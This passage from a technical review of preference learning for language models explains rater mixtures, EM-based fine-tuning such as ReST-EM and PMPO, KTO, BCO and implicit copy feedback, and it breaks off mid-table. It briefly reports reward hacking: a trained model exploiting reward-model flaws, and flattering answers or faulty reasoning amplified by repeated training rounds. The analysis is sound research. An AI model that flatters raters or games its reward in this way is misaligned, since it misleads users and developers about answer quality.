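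*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), shows that anonymous pairwise comparisons can determine the scores and sizes of two groups with different preferences. The result holds in all but a vanishingly small set of cases, provided there are exactly two groups and each follows Bradley-Terry on a fixed list of at least five items. Four items are too few because two groups ranking $n$ items have $2n-1$ unknowns, and the data supply one win rate for each pair. Four items therefore give 6 win rates for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 for 9.

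The two results are compatible because exactly opposite tastes and exact indifference both belong to the exceptional set that Zhang and colleagues exclude. Their theorem also assumes that every win rate is known exactly, and near an exceptional case it could take an enormous amount of data to tell the possibilities apart. An LLM's outputs also aren't a fixed list of five items. Pairwise choices can sometimes identify hidden groups, but a developer with one comparison per rater shouldn't count on that.

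Another option is to record who made each comparison. If two halves of the raters have opposite favourites and each rater picks their favourite 80% of the time, one rater's choices on two similar pairs will match with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, compared with 0.5 for raters with no preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that linking just two labels from the same annotator improves training. Determining one person's full set of weights requires at least as many sufficiently varied comparisons as there are features, and a realistic reward model has very many features.

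Chidambaram and colleagues tested the three-way choice on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice. The table gives the share of held-out comparisons that the best-matching policy got right:

| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy for all | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, best of two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
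| EM-DPO, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Groups known in advance | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to training with known groups remained. Part of the gain may come from picking the best of three, which conveys more information than picking the better of two even when there are no groups to find. In a second experiment, simulated users from four countries answered 32 survey questions each. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single policy for Britain and Pakistan and slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, but it separated preferred from rejected answers by a wider margin for all four.

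### One policy for several groups

A developer who knows a user's group can serve that group's policy. For a new user the group is unknown, and the developer may have to combine the policies into one. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the policy whose worst-off group gets the highest reward:

$$\max_\pi \min_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it gets from the shared policy.

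The max-min rule can pick a different answer from the one that minimises regret. Suppose the first group values answers A and B at 0.3 and 0.2, and the second values them at 0.5 and 1. The worst-off group gets 0.3 from A and 0.2 from B, so the max-min rule picks A. But A gives the second group 0.5 less than its favourite, while B gives the first group only 0.1 less than its favourite, so minimising regret picks B.

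Regret suits comparison data better than the max-min rule does, because comparisons don't fix the zero point of a group's rewards. Adding 1 to both of the first group's values switches the max-min rule's decision from A to B, since the worst-off group now gets 0.5 from A and 1 from B. A developer who uses the max-min rule has to set a common zero point for all groups by some other means. Regret is the difference between two of a group's rewards, so the added constant cancels out. Using regret still requires assuming that a unit of reward means the same in every group, which comparisons can't establish either.

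In the survey experiment, the largest regret of any group was 1.73 with the minimax-regret policy and 3.18 with a single DPO policy. In the personality experiment, the figures were 3.44 and 4.14. Chidambaram and colleagues calculated these regrets from the policies that EM-DPO had learned for each group, so the regrets measure how fairly the shared policy treats the groups that EM found, but not any group that EM missed or merged with its opposite.

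## How does expectation-maximisation train the model itself?

The methods so far use EM to learn about raters, but EM can also train the policy directly. To do this, the developer treats success as observed and the output as the latent variable. For example, a record might show that a tenant approved of a chatbot's answer but omit the answer itself. The missing answer was probably one that the policy writes often and that tenants tend to like. EM calculates how probable each answer is, given the approval, and then trains the policy to write answers in those proportions.

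### Approval as the observation

Let $S=1$ mean that a rater approves of an output, and let $a(y)$ be the approval rate of output $y$, the probability that a rater approves of it. The prompt stays fixed here, so the formulas leave it out. EM maximises the logarithm of the policy's expected approval:

$$\log P(S=1) = \log \sum_y \pi(y)\,a(y).$$

This is the likelihood from the general form of EM, with the output in place of the hidden judgement. For the current policy $\pi_t$, the E-step applies Bayes' rule:

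$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,a(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_t(y)\,a(y).$$

The M-step then looks for the policy that maximises $\sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y)$. This is ordinary fine-tuning on outputs drawn from $q$.

The developer can draw from $q$ without calculating it. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 answers, a rater judges each one, and the developer discards those the rater rejects. The number of copies of an answer that remain is proportional to how often the policy writes it times how often raters approve of it, which is the numerator of $q$. The common recipe of sampling outputs, keeping the approved ones and fine-tuning on them is therefore an EM step, in which sampling and filtering make up the E-step and fine-tuning is the M-step.

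Suppose the policy gives one of three answers to a question about leases:

| Answer | Starting probability | Approval rate | Approved out of 1,000 | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.23 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 150 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 180 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Raters approve 430 of the 1,000 answers, so expected approval starts at 0.43. One exact step raises it to 0.60. In general, a step raises expected approval by the variance of the approval rates divided by their mean, which here is 0.072/0.43, or 0.17. The gain is never negative, and it is zero only when all the answers the policy still gives have the same approval rate.

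### What happens after many steps?

If the approval rates stay the same, each exact step multiplies the policy by them again. After $t$ steps,

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,a(y)^t.$$

Answer C starts 0.4 times as likely as answer A, and each step multiplies that ratio by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. After five steps, C has a probability of 0.93 and expected approval is 0.87. The procedure can only choose among answers that the starting policy already produces, because an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its approval rate. A neural network follows this formula only approximately, because it learns from a finite sample and raising one answer's probability also raises that of similar answers.

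Since $a^t = \exp(t\log a)$, the formula has the same form as the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, with $\log a$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/t$. Five EM steps therefore lead to the same policy as training on that reward with a KL coefficient of 0.2. Even if the developer never chose a KL penalty, the number of rounds has the same effect as its coefficient, and each extra round lets the policy move further from the starting model.

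Random errors by raters slow the process. If each recorded verdict is correct with probability 0.8, the three approval rates shrink towards one half, to 0.32, 0.50 and 0.74. One step then raises true expected approval to 0.52 instead of 0.60. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so more rounds still lead to C.

Systematic errors in the ratings compound with each EM step. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one opens with a compliment, so raters approve of it 66% of the time and of the other 60% of the time. Each step multiplies the probability of the flattering answer relative to the other by 1.1, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1.6 after five steps, 2.6 after ten and 6.7 after twenty. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 66% more precise. A Dawid-Skene model estimates whether a verdict is right, but this use of EM has no model of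 the rater and treats every approval as correct.

### From robots to language models

The idea is older than language models. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989. By mapping the rule onto a form of EM, they proved that under certain conditions it always raises the average reward, even though it can change the model's parameters by a large amount at once. Gradient methods usually guarantee this only for small steps.

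*Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) then generalised the approach so that a robot could learn from immediate rewards by fitting its past actions, weighting each one according to its reward. Unlike an approval rate, a reward can be negative, so methods of this kind often use $\exp(\text{reward})$ as the weight.

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, extended this to neural networks that choose long sequences of movements. Their method, MPO, learns an estimate $Q$ of the total future reward that follows each action. In the E-step it reweights the current policy's actions in proportion to

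$$\pi_t(\text{action})\,\exp(Q/\eta).$$

The temperature $\eta$ sets how sharply the weights favour the best actions. With the approval rates above in place of $Q$, a temperature of 0.5 gives answer C a probability of 0.44 after one step, and a temperature of 0.1 gives it 0.97. A good temperature is hard to guess because rewards have no natural scale, so in MPO the developer sets a maximum KL divergence for the step and the algorithm calculates $\eta$ from that. The M-step fits the network to the reweighted actions under a second KL limit, which reduces the risk of overfitting to a small sample.

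MPO's E-step initially maximises expected value minus a KL penalty, which is also the objective of RLHF. Abdolmaleki and colleagues then replace the penalty with a hard limit. They also describe PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, as carrying out an E-step on the network itself, which leaves no separate M-step. Filtering followed by fine-tuning is therefore closely related to RLHF, and the two differ mainly in how often the developer collects new outputs.

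### ReST-EM

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied the recipe, which they called ReST-EM, to PaLM 2, a long-obsolete family of Google language models. A program checked each solution by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or by running tests on the code. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. The researchers kept up to ten correct solutions per problem and fine-tuned the original model on them each time. Restarting from the original model doesn't undo the compounding described above, because the solutions still come from the most recently fine-tuned model.

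The cap of ten brings the weighting of problems closer to that of an exact E-step, which gives every problem the same total weight because $q$ sums to one for each prompt. Keeping every correct solution would weight each problem by its success rate. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time would contribute about 29 of its 32 solutions, and one that it solves 10% of the time would contribute about three. The cap reduces the ratio between the two from nine to roughly three.

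On the maths benchmark, ReST-EM raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger. Training on the model's own correct solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, even when both sets had one solution per problem. Three rounds brought the larger model to 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many samples. In programming, however, a second round lowered the test score while performance on the training problems kept rising, which Singh and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small set of problems.

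Singh and colleagues show that several other methods fit the expectation-maximisation framework. Rejection sampling fine-tuning runs one round of it. RAFT works in small batches and keeps the highest-scoring output for each prompt. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) gives the model one attempt at a problem. If the model fails, STaR shows it the right answer and asks for a solution that leads there. They tried such hints in preliminary experiments and got many more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. A program that checks only the final answer accepts all of these solutions, so later rounds can amplify this systematic error.

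### Learning from rejected outputs

Filtering discards every rejected output, even though rejections are evidence too. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues showed how to use rejected outputs without changing the objective. Their method, preference-based MPO (PMPO), works with unpaired feedback, so a prompt can have only approved outputs or only rejected ones.

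Their derivation starts by rewriting the E-step. If raters either approve or reject, an output's approval rate is one minus its rejection rate $b(y)$. Let $Z'$ be the share of the reference model's outputs that raters reject. The E-step then gives

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(1-b(y)\big)}{1-Z'}.$$

Putting this into the M-step's objective splits it in two:

$$\sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y) = \frac{1}{1-Z'}\Big[\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\pi(y) - \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,b(y)\log\pi(y)\Big].$$

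The first sum in the brackets equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. The second is $Z'$ times the average of $\log\pi(y)$ over rejected outputs. Multiplying everything by $(1-Z')/Z'$ doesn't alter which policy is best for the prompt, and it leaves

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\log\pi(y)\big] - \frac{1}{Z'}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi) + \text{constant}.$$

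PMPO trains the policy to make rejected outputs less likely while staying close to the reference model. The KL penalty that keeps it close follows from the algebra, whereas in RLHF the developer adds one as a safeguard. The two penalties also run in opposite directions. RLHF's averages over the policy's outputs and penalises text that the reference model would hardly ever write, while PMPO's averages over the reference model's outputs and penalises the policy for becoming less likely to write them. Rejections can improve a model this way because the reference model can already produce good outputs, and making the bad ones less likely leaves more probability for the good ones.

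PMPO combines this with the ordinary objective for approved outputs:

$$J(\pi) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{approved}}\big[\log\pi(y)\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\log\pi(y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi).$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$, the share of weight given to approvals, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest 0.5 when both kinds of feedback are equally reliable. The derivation assumes that raters approve anything they don't reject. That is a strong assumption when users mostly don't react at all. The next section discusses it along with KTO, another method for unpaired feedback.

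### How strong must the KL term be?

In the three-answer example, the rejection rates are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and raters reject 57% of all answers. The exact KL weight is 1/0.57, or 1.75. To see what other values do, collect the terms of the rejection-only objective that involve each answer. Up to a constant, the objective is a sum of $w(y)\log\pi(y)$ with weights

$$w(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\beta - \frac{b(y)}{Z'}\right).$$

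If all the weights are positive, the best policy is proportional to them. With $\beta=1.75$, its probabilities are 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42, exactly the result of training on approved answers. With $\beta=2$, they are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36, a more cautious step. Below about 1.40, answer A's weight turns negative and the policy drops A. The weights add up to $\beta-1$, so when $\beta$ is 1 or less, the objective pushes away from text at least as strongly as it pulls towards it, and does too little to determine what replaces the rejected answers.

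Experiments on simulated robots are consistent with this. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tried KL weights from 0 to 2 on tasks such as making a humanoid figure walk. When they trained on rejections alone, the robot learned well only with a weight above 1, and performance could collapse quickly without the KL term. Training on approvals alone worked about equally well at every weight. They used a weight of 2 for their other rejection-only experiments. In the setups where they marked the worse two of every four samples as rejected, $Z'$ is one half, so 2 is also the exact value.

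PMPO simplifies by applying one KL weight to all prompts. If raters reject 90% of the outputs for one prompt and 10% for another, the exact weights are 1.1 for the first and 10 for the second. A uniform weight of 2 is then more cautious than necessary on the first prompt and far too low on the second, where training can push the model further from the rejected outputs than the rejections justify.

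The KL term also has to be accurate. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so a developer can calculate the divergence exactly at each position of a sampled text and add up the results. Without access to those probabilities, the developer needs many samples from the reference model, a requirement that Abdolmaleki and colleagues name as a limitation.

### Do rejections help in practice?

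One experiment used 140,000 recorded attempts by a robot arm to stack objects, many of them bad. The researchers trained a second network on all the attempts to estimate how well things would go after each action, then used it to label the actions in the first 40,000 attempts as accepted or rejected. Imitating all 140,000 attempts served as the KL term.

| What the robot learned from | Average reward |
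|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Accepted actions and imitation | 26 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Rejected actions and imitation | 77 |
| Accepted actions, rejected actions and imitation | 93 |

Pure imitation copies the bad attempts along with the good ones, and the accepted actions were too few to make up for that. The rejections marked what not to copy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that how they built the dataset made the effect strong, and that the effect may be weaker in more natural settings.

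They also trained a language model, Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters, on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, the model generated four answers, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers labelled the top two accepted and the bottom two rejected. For DPO, they paired the best answer with the worst. PMPO learned faster with both kinds of label than with either alone, and its rewards were competitive with DPO's. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the trained model's answers above those of the original Gemma.

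The version that learned fastest was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Partway through training, it developed what Abdolmaleki and colleagues call a pathological behaviour, and its win rate with GPT-4 fell. The power-of-$t$ formula suggests something like this would happen, since a policy that moves faster towards high recorded approval also reaches the errors in it sooner.

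The Gemma experiment is weak evidence of how well PMPO would work with feedback from ordinary users. One reward model labelled every answer by the same standard. The labels were also relative, so a good answer counted as rejected if two of the other three were better. Users give a thumbs up or down to few answers, and each user has a different threshold.

PMPO also treats a binary label as certain. One thumbs-up sets an output's approval rate to 1, even if the rater clicked it by accident. Random differences between raters average out over many outputs, but a careless rater's label still counts as much as a careful one's. The derivation would work with any probability in place of 0 and 1, so a developer could first estimate reliability with a Dawid-Skene-type model, then enter a thumbs-up that has an 80% chance of being sincere as 0.8 of an approval and 0.2 of a rejection. Adjusting $\alpha$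 is a cruder remedy because it discounts all approvals or all rejections by the same amount.

### How much should negative examples count?

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question with a simpler algorithm. It multiplies the gradient of each sample's log-probability by $r-V$, where $r$ is the reward and $V$ is a baseline that the developer sets. If $r$ is 1 for an approved output and 0 for a rejected one, then with a baseline of 0, rejected outputs have no effect on the update, as in ReST-EM. With a baseline of 0.5, approved and rejected outputs have equal weight.

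They study off-policy training, where the outputs come from an earlier version of the policy or from another model. Logged user feedback is nearly always off-policy. They prove that the policy will improve if the baseline is below the expected reward of the outputs in the data. For off-policy training, they advise giving more weight to positive examples than to negative ones, whereas training on the policy's own fresh outputs can safely use both. Experiments on simple choice problems and on language models solving reasoning tasks support the analysis.

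In the three-answer example, the expected reward is 0.43. A baseline of 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.48 and an expected approval of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for a baseline of 0. Some negative weight therefore speeds up learning. At a baseline of 0.43, the positive and negative weights sum to zero, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The stacking robot seems to contradict this advice, because it learned far more from rejections than from approvals and all its data were old recordings. But PMPO's KL term gives every output from the reference model a positive weight, which has the same effect as lowering the baseline. Rearranging the rejection-only weights from above gives

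$$w(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(a(y)-V\big), \qquad V = 1-\beta Z'.$$

The expected approval is $1-Z'$, so the baseline lies below it exactly when $\beta$ is greater than 1. Arnal and colleagues' condition is therefore the same as PMPO's requirement on the KL weight. A developer can rely heavily on negative examples as long as another term in the objective, such as imitation of the reference model, keeps the total weight positive.

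### Reasoning as the latent variable

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Feedback usually covers only the answer, so it doesn't show which reasoning deserved the credit. In *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2026) treat the reasoning as the latent variable and the correct answer as observed. The E-step should draw reasoning that is probable given both the question and the correct answer. Doing this exactly is infeasible because there are far too many possible chains of reasoning. They therefore sample in an easier way, discard the samples that end in a wrong answer and train on the rest, a method they call filtered EM.

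Their experiments compare three ways of drawing the samples. The first gives the model only the question, as ReST-EM does. The second is STaR, which reveals the correct answer only after a failed attempt. The third, prompt posterior sampling, puts the correct answer in the prompt every time.

They tested these methods on predicting human ratings, with the rater's score as the correct answer. They used HelpSteer2, which rates each response on five qualities, and a dataset of summaries of online posts, which rates each summary on four. They trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 examples at a time. Prompt posterior sampling had the highest accuracy in 22 of 25 comparisons on HelpSteer2 and in 15 of 20 on the summaries. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model matched 28% of HelpSteer2's correctness scores before training. It reached 44% with prompt posterior sampling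 and 41% with STaR, but stayed at 27% when it was given only the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without training on the ratings, scored 31%.

Better reasoning may explain only part of these gains. One model rose from 5% to 73% on the coherence of summaries. This jump suggests that the model mainly learned which marks raters usually give, and no baseline always guessed the most common mark. Lee and colleagues calculate that so many wins would be unlikely by chance, but the comparisons share models and data, so they provide less independent evidence than their number implies.

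Prompt posterior sampling treats a rating as the correct answer, so if a rater gives a low mark by mistake or because of an unusual taste, the model writes a justification for that mark and is then trained on it. The filter checks that the score matches the rater's, so it can't detect either problem.

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), avoids showing the model the label for this very reason. Their LatentRM is a reward model in two parts. A language model writes an evaluation $z$ of the candidate outputs, and a second network reads it and gives each output a numerical score. People's rankings $f$ are the observed data. Training maximises a lower bound on their log-probability:

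$$\log p(f) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(f \mid z)\big].$$

A full E-step would draw the evaluations from a distribution that takes the human ranking into account. LatentRM draws them from the current language model instead, which makes the bound looser. Suppose one evaluation gives the human ranking a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and the model writes each with probability 0.5. The left side of the bound is then $\ln 0.5$, or $-0.69$, and the right side is $-1.20$. The scoring network and the language model learn from the same samples. The scoring network learns to make the human ranking more probable. The language model writes eight evaluations for each prompt, and training reinforces those that helped the scoring network more than average.

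Starting from a 4-billion-parameter model, LatentRM chose the better output 82.8% of the time on RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models notice small errors and ignore style. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data reached 75.7%. A baseline that also wrote evaluations, but whose two parts were trained towards separate goals, reached 81.7%. On a second benchmark, the gap between LatentRM and this baseline was 0.2 points. All the results come from a single run, so the evidence for writing an evaluation first is much stronger than the evidence for the latent-variable objective.

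Lee, Bai and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy with RLHF, and had another LLM compare the policies' outputs on about 1,000 prompts. The policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons with the policy from the ordinary reward model, and 56.9% with the untrained model. It won 52.0% against the policy from the two-goal baseline, which could be chance. On safety data, LatentRM's rankings agreed less with the reference rankings than the ordinary reward model's did (a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.93). The researchers suspect this is because LatentRM learned mostly from general conversation and mathematics, which made up 70% of the training data.

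## What can be learned from one-sided, sparse or missing ratings?

When a user presses thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, the rating applies to that answer alone. DPO can't use it, because its loss requires a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. PMPO can, as can two other methods from 2024, KTO and BCO, which adapt the DPO loss to single ratings. But all three methods still require ratings, and most users don't give them. A missing rating is harder to learn from, because the user may have liked the answer or hated it.

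### Verdicts measured against a reference point

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

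In KTO, the "gain" on an output is how much training has raised its log-probability:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model, which is the average of $r$ over the outputs that the policy writes. The loss on one verdict is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the rater approved,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)\big] & \text{if the rater rejected.}\end{cases}$$

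The loss is low for an approved output when $r$ is well above the average, and for a rejected output when $r$ is well below it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off on either side. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable outputs count. A developer with nine rejections for every approval could make $\lambda_D$ nine times $\lambda_U$ to give approvals and rejections the same total weight. Calculating $z_0$ exactly would take too long, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching prompts with outputs written for other prompts, and treat it as a constant when updating the policy.

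The psychology inspired this kind of loss more than it describes raters. A gambler can see the sums at stake, but a chatbot user never sees $r$ or $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues call such losses "human-aware", but say they don't mean that a simple formula fully captures human behaviour. The reference point is also the same for every rater, so a thumbs-down from someone who rejects most answers counts as much as one from someone who rarely complains.

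### Verdicts as labels for a classifier

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the policy as if it were a classifier that predicts whether an output was approved or rejected. The classifier's score is $\beta r$ minus a shift $\delta$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta r-\delta)$ for an approved output and $-\log\sigma(\delta-\beta r)$ for a rejected one.

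A little algebra connects this to DPO. Take an approved output with score $u$ and a rejected one with score $v$, both after subtracting the shift. Then

$$(1+e^{-u})(1+e^{v}) = 1 + e^{-(u-v)} + e^{-u} + e^{v}.$$

The logarithm of the left side is BCO's loss on the two outputs. DPO's loss on them as a pair would be $\log(1+e^{-(u-v)})$, which leaves out the last two terms, so it is always smaller. Minimising BCO's loss thus lowers an upper bound on DPO's. The sum of the two extra terms is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the outputs' values of $\beta r$, so BCO sets $\delta$ halfway between the average value for approved outputs and the average for rejected ones.

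KTO and BCO differ most on verdicts that contradict the policy. Let $p$ be the value of the sigmoid in either loss, which is close to 0 for such verdicts. Differentiating the losses shows that BCO pushes the policy towards the verdict with strength $1-p$, while KTO pushes with strength $p(1-p)$ times its weight. With a weight of 1, the strengths at $p=0.05$ are 0.95 for BCO and 0.05 for KTO, and at $p=0.9$ they are 0.10 and 0.09. KTO therefore almost ignores a verdict that strongly contradicts the policy. As with RE-PO, this limits the harm from a misclick, but it also discounts a lawyer's correction of a common legal mistake.

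### How well does KTO work?

To test KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair in comparison data into one approved and one rejected output. KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, all long obsolete. It also matched DPO when trained on up to 90% fewer approved outputs.

Matching DPO on the smaller models is an easy test to pass, because in a related experiment preference training barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters. The same experiment included a simplified PPO that gave every preferred output a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. This version matched DPO on a 13-billion-parameter model, where differences between methods were large enough to measure, but did much worse than DPO at 30 billion.

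*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) extends KTO to a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing it token by token. It replaces $z_0$ with the average of $r$ over the current batch, which requires no extra computation. An LLM judge preferred the trained model to its starting version about 66% of the time on one dataset and 62% on another. Approved outputs helped more than rejected ones, the opposite of what happened with PMPO's block-stacking robot, so which kind of verdict helps more seems to depend on the task. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

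KTO's original tests and those of Jindal and colleagues used datasets in which every output had a label. A deployed chatbot gets labels only from users who choose to give them.

### Which users respond, and to what?

The best figure for how rarely users respond is still Meta's, with hearts on about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages. Less is known about who those users are. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) describes a scarcity of research on how users experience feedback forms. If the users who respond are unusually patient, angry or fond of chatting, a model trained on their ratings will learn that group's tastes.

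Frik and colleagues examined the feedback forms in 32 products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and several eBay features, and had 24 eBay experts rate a selection of them. Common problems were hard-to-find forms, unclear wording and little attention to what users gain by responding. The researchers then designed their own form and tested it with 13 eBay buyers and sellers. Thumbs icons did better than star and flag icons, but some users thought the thumbs were only for voting on an answer and wouldn't have used them to report a serious harm.

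Thirteen people are enough to reveal a misunderstanding but not to show how common it is. If it is common, thumbs-down data will undercount the worst answers. Changing the icon also changes the feedback model $p(f \mid v, \text{rater})$, so verdicts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. Frik and colleagues also cite an analysis of ChatGPT's feedback form, which found that it encourages quick, frequent comments on performance and discourages users from discussing problems together.

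### Liked but not copied

Implicit feedback needs no form. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use copying as their main example. In their model, the developer records a copy only if the user likes the answer and also acts on it. If the user likes the answer with probability $a$ and acts with probability $t$, then

$$P(\text{copy}) = a\,t.$$

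Suppose a chatbot writes code and also gives advice:

| | Code | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that users like | 50% | 80% |
| Share of liked answers that users copy | 40% | 2% |
| Share of all answers that users copy | 20% | 1.6% |
| Share of uncopied answers that users like | 37.5% | 79.7% |

A developer who treats silence as dislike will train the reward model to predict the copy rate. The model will score code 12.5 times as high as advice, although users like the advice more often. Of every 1,000 pieces of advice, the developer will label 984 "disliked", including 784 that users liked.

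This error does less damage than it seems to if users are equally likely to copy any answer they like to a given prompt. RLHF only compares answers to the same prompt, and the better-liked answer still has the higher copy rate, but the gap between copy rates is much smaller than the gap in how often users like the answers. If users like one piece of advice 80% of the time and another 40%, and copy 2% of the answers they like, the copy rates differ by only 0.8 percentage points, so training only weakly favors the better advice.

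The damage is worse when answers to the same prompt differ in how easy they are to copy. A tenant in a dispute with her landlord may copy a ready-made letter but only read an explanation of her rights, even if the explanation helps her more. A policy trained with copying as positive feedback would learn to write the letter rather than the explanation.

### Correcting for the chance of acting

If the chance of acting is known, a developer can correct the loss. A silent answer keeps the ordinary loss for "disliked", and a copied one gets

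$$\tilde\ell_{\text{copied}} = \frac{1}{t}\,\ell_{\text{liked}} - \frac{1-t}{t}\,\ell_{\text{disliked}}.$$

This is Natarajan and colleagues' correction for noisy class labels. One error rate is $1-t$, the fraction of liked answers that people don't copy, and the other is zero because nobody copies an answer they dislike. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels.

Positive-unlabelled learning treats copied answers as positive examples and the rest as an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. Its standard form assumes that the copied answers are a random sample of the liked ones, so the same $t$ applies to all of them. If half the chatbot's answers are code and half are advice, and users like 65% of them overall and copy 10.8%, the overall $t$ is about 0.17. Dividing each type's copy rate by this figure gives the impossible result that users like 120% of the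 code, and 10% of the advice. Dividing both rates by the same $t$ also keeps them in the same order, so the type that is copied more always appears to be liked more.

Propensity weighting divides the rate of observed actions by the chance that a user acts on an answer they like, using a separate chance for each kind of answer. This recovers the true values of 50% for code (20% / 0.4) and 80% for advice (1.6% / 0.02). But each copied piece of advice then counts as 50 likes and −49 dislikes, so chance has a large effect. With 1,000 pieces of advice, the estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and each extra copy raises the estimate by 5 points. The correction is also sensitive to errors in the assumed chance of acting, $t$. A developer who thinks users copy 4% of the advice they like, not 2%, will conclude that they like only 40% of it and rank code first again.

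### Estimating liking and acting together

The chance of acting is usually unknown, so Wang and colleagues estimate it along with the reward. Their method, ImplicitRM, adds two small networks to a frozen language model, one to predict $a$ and one to predict $t$. A copied answer must be one that the user liked and acted on. A silent answer belongs to one of three hidden groups, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. With the true values from the example, the probabilities are:

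| Hidden group | Silent code | Silent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, but the user didn't act | 37.5% | 79.7% |
| Disliked, though the user would have copied a good answer | 25.0% | 0.4% |
| Disliked, and the user wouldn't have copied any answer | 37.5% | 19.9% |

Both networks then train on these probabilities, and the method recalculates them for the next batch. This is EM with a partial M-step. A piece of advice with no feedback now counts as 0.8 of a like instead of a full dislike.

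Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a user acts is independent of whether they like the answer. This fails if delighted users copy more readily than mildly satisfied ones. They also assume that a copy always means approval, which excludes misclicks and the tenant who copies a sentence to ask a lawyer whether it is wrong. Their proof that the method's loss is unbiased holds only if the group probabilities are already correct, but those probabilities depend on $a$, which the method is supposed to find.

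To test the method, they took three datasets with explicit ratings, turned the ratings into "liked" or "disliked", and simulated the copying. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
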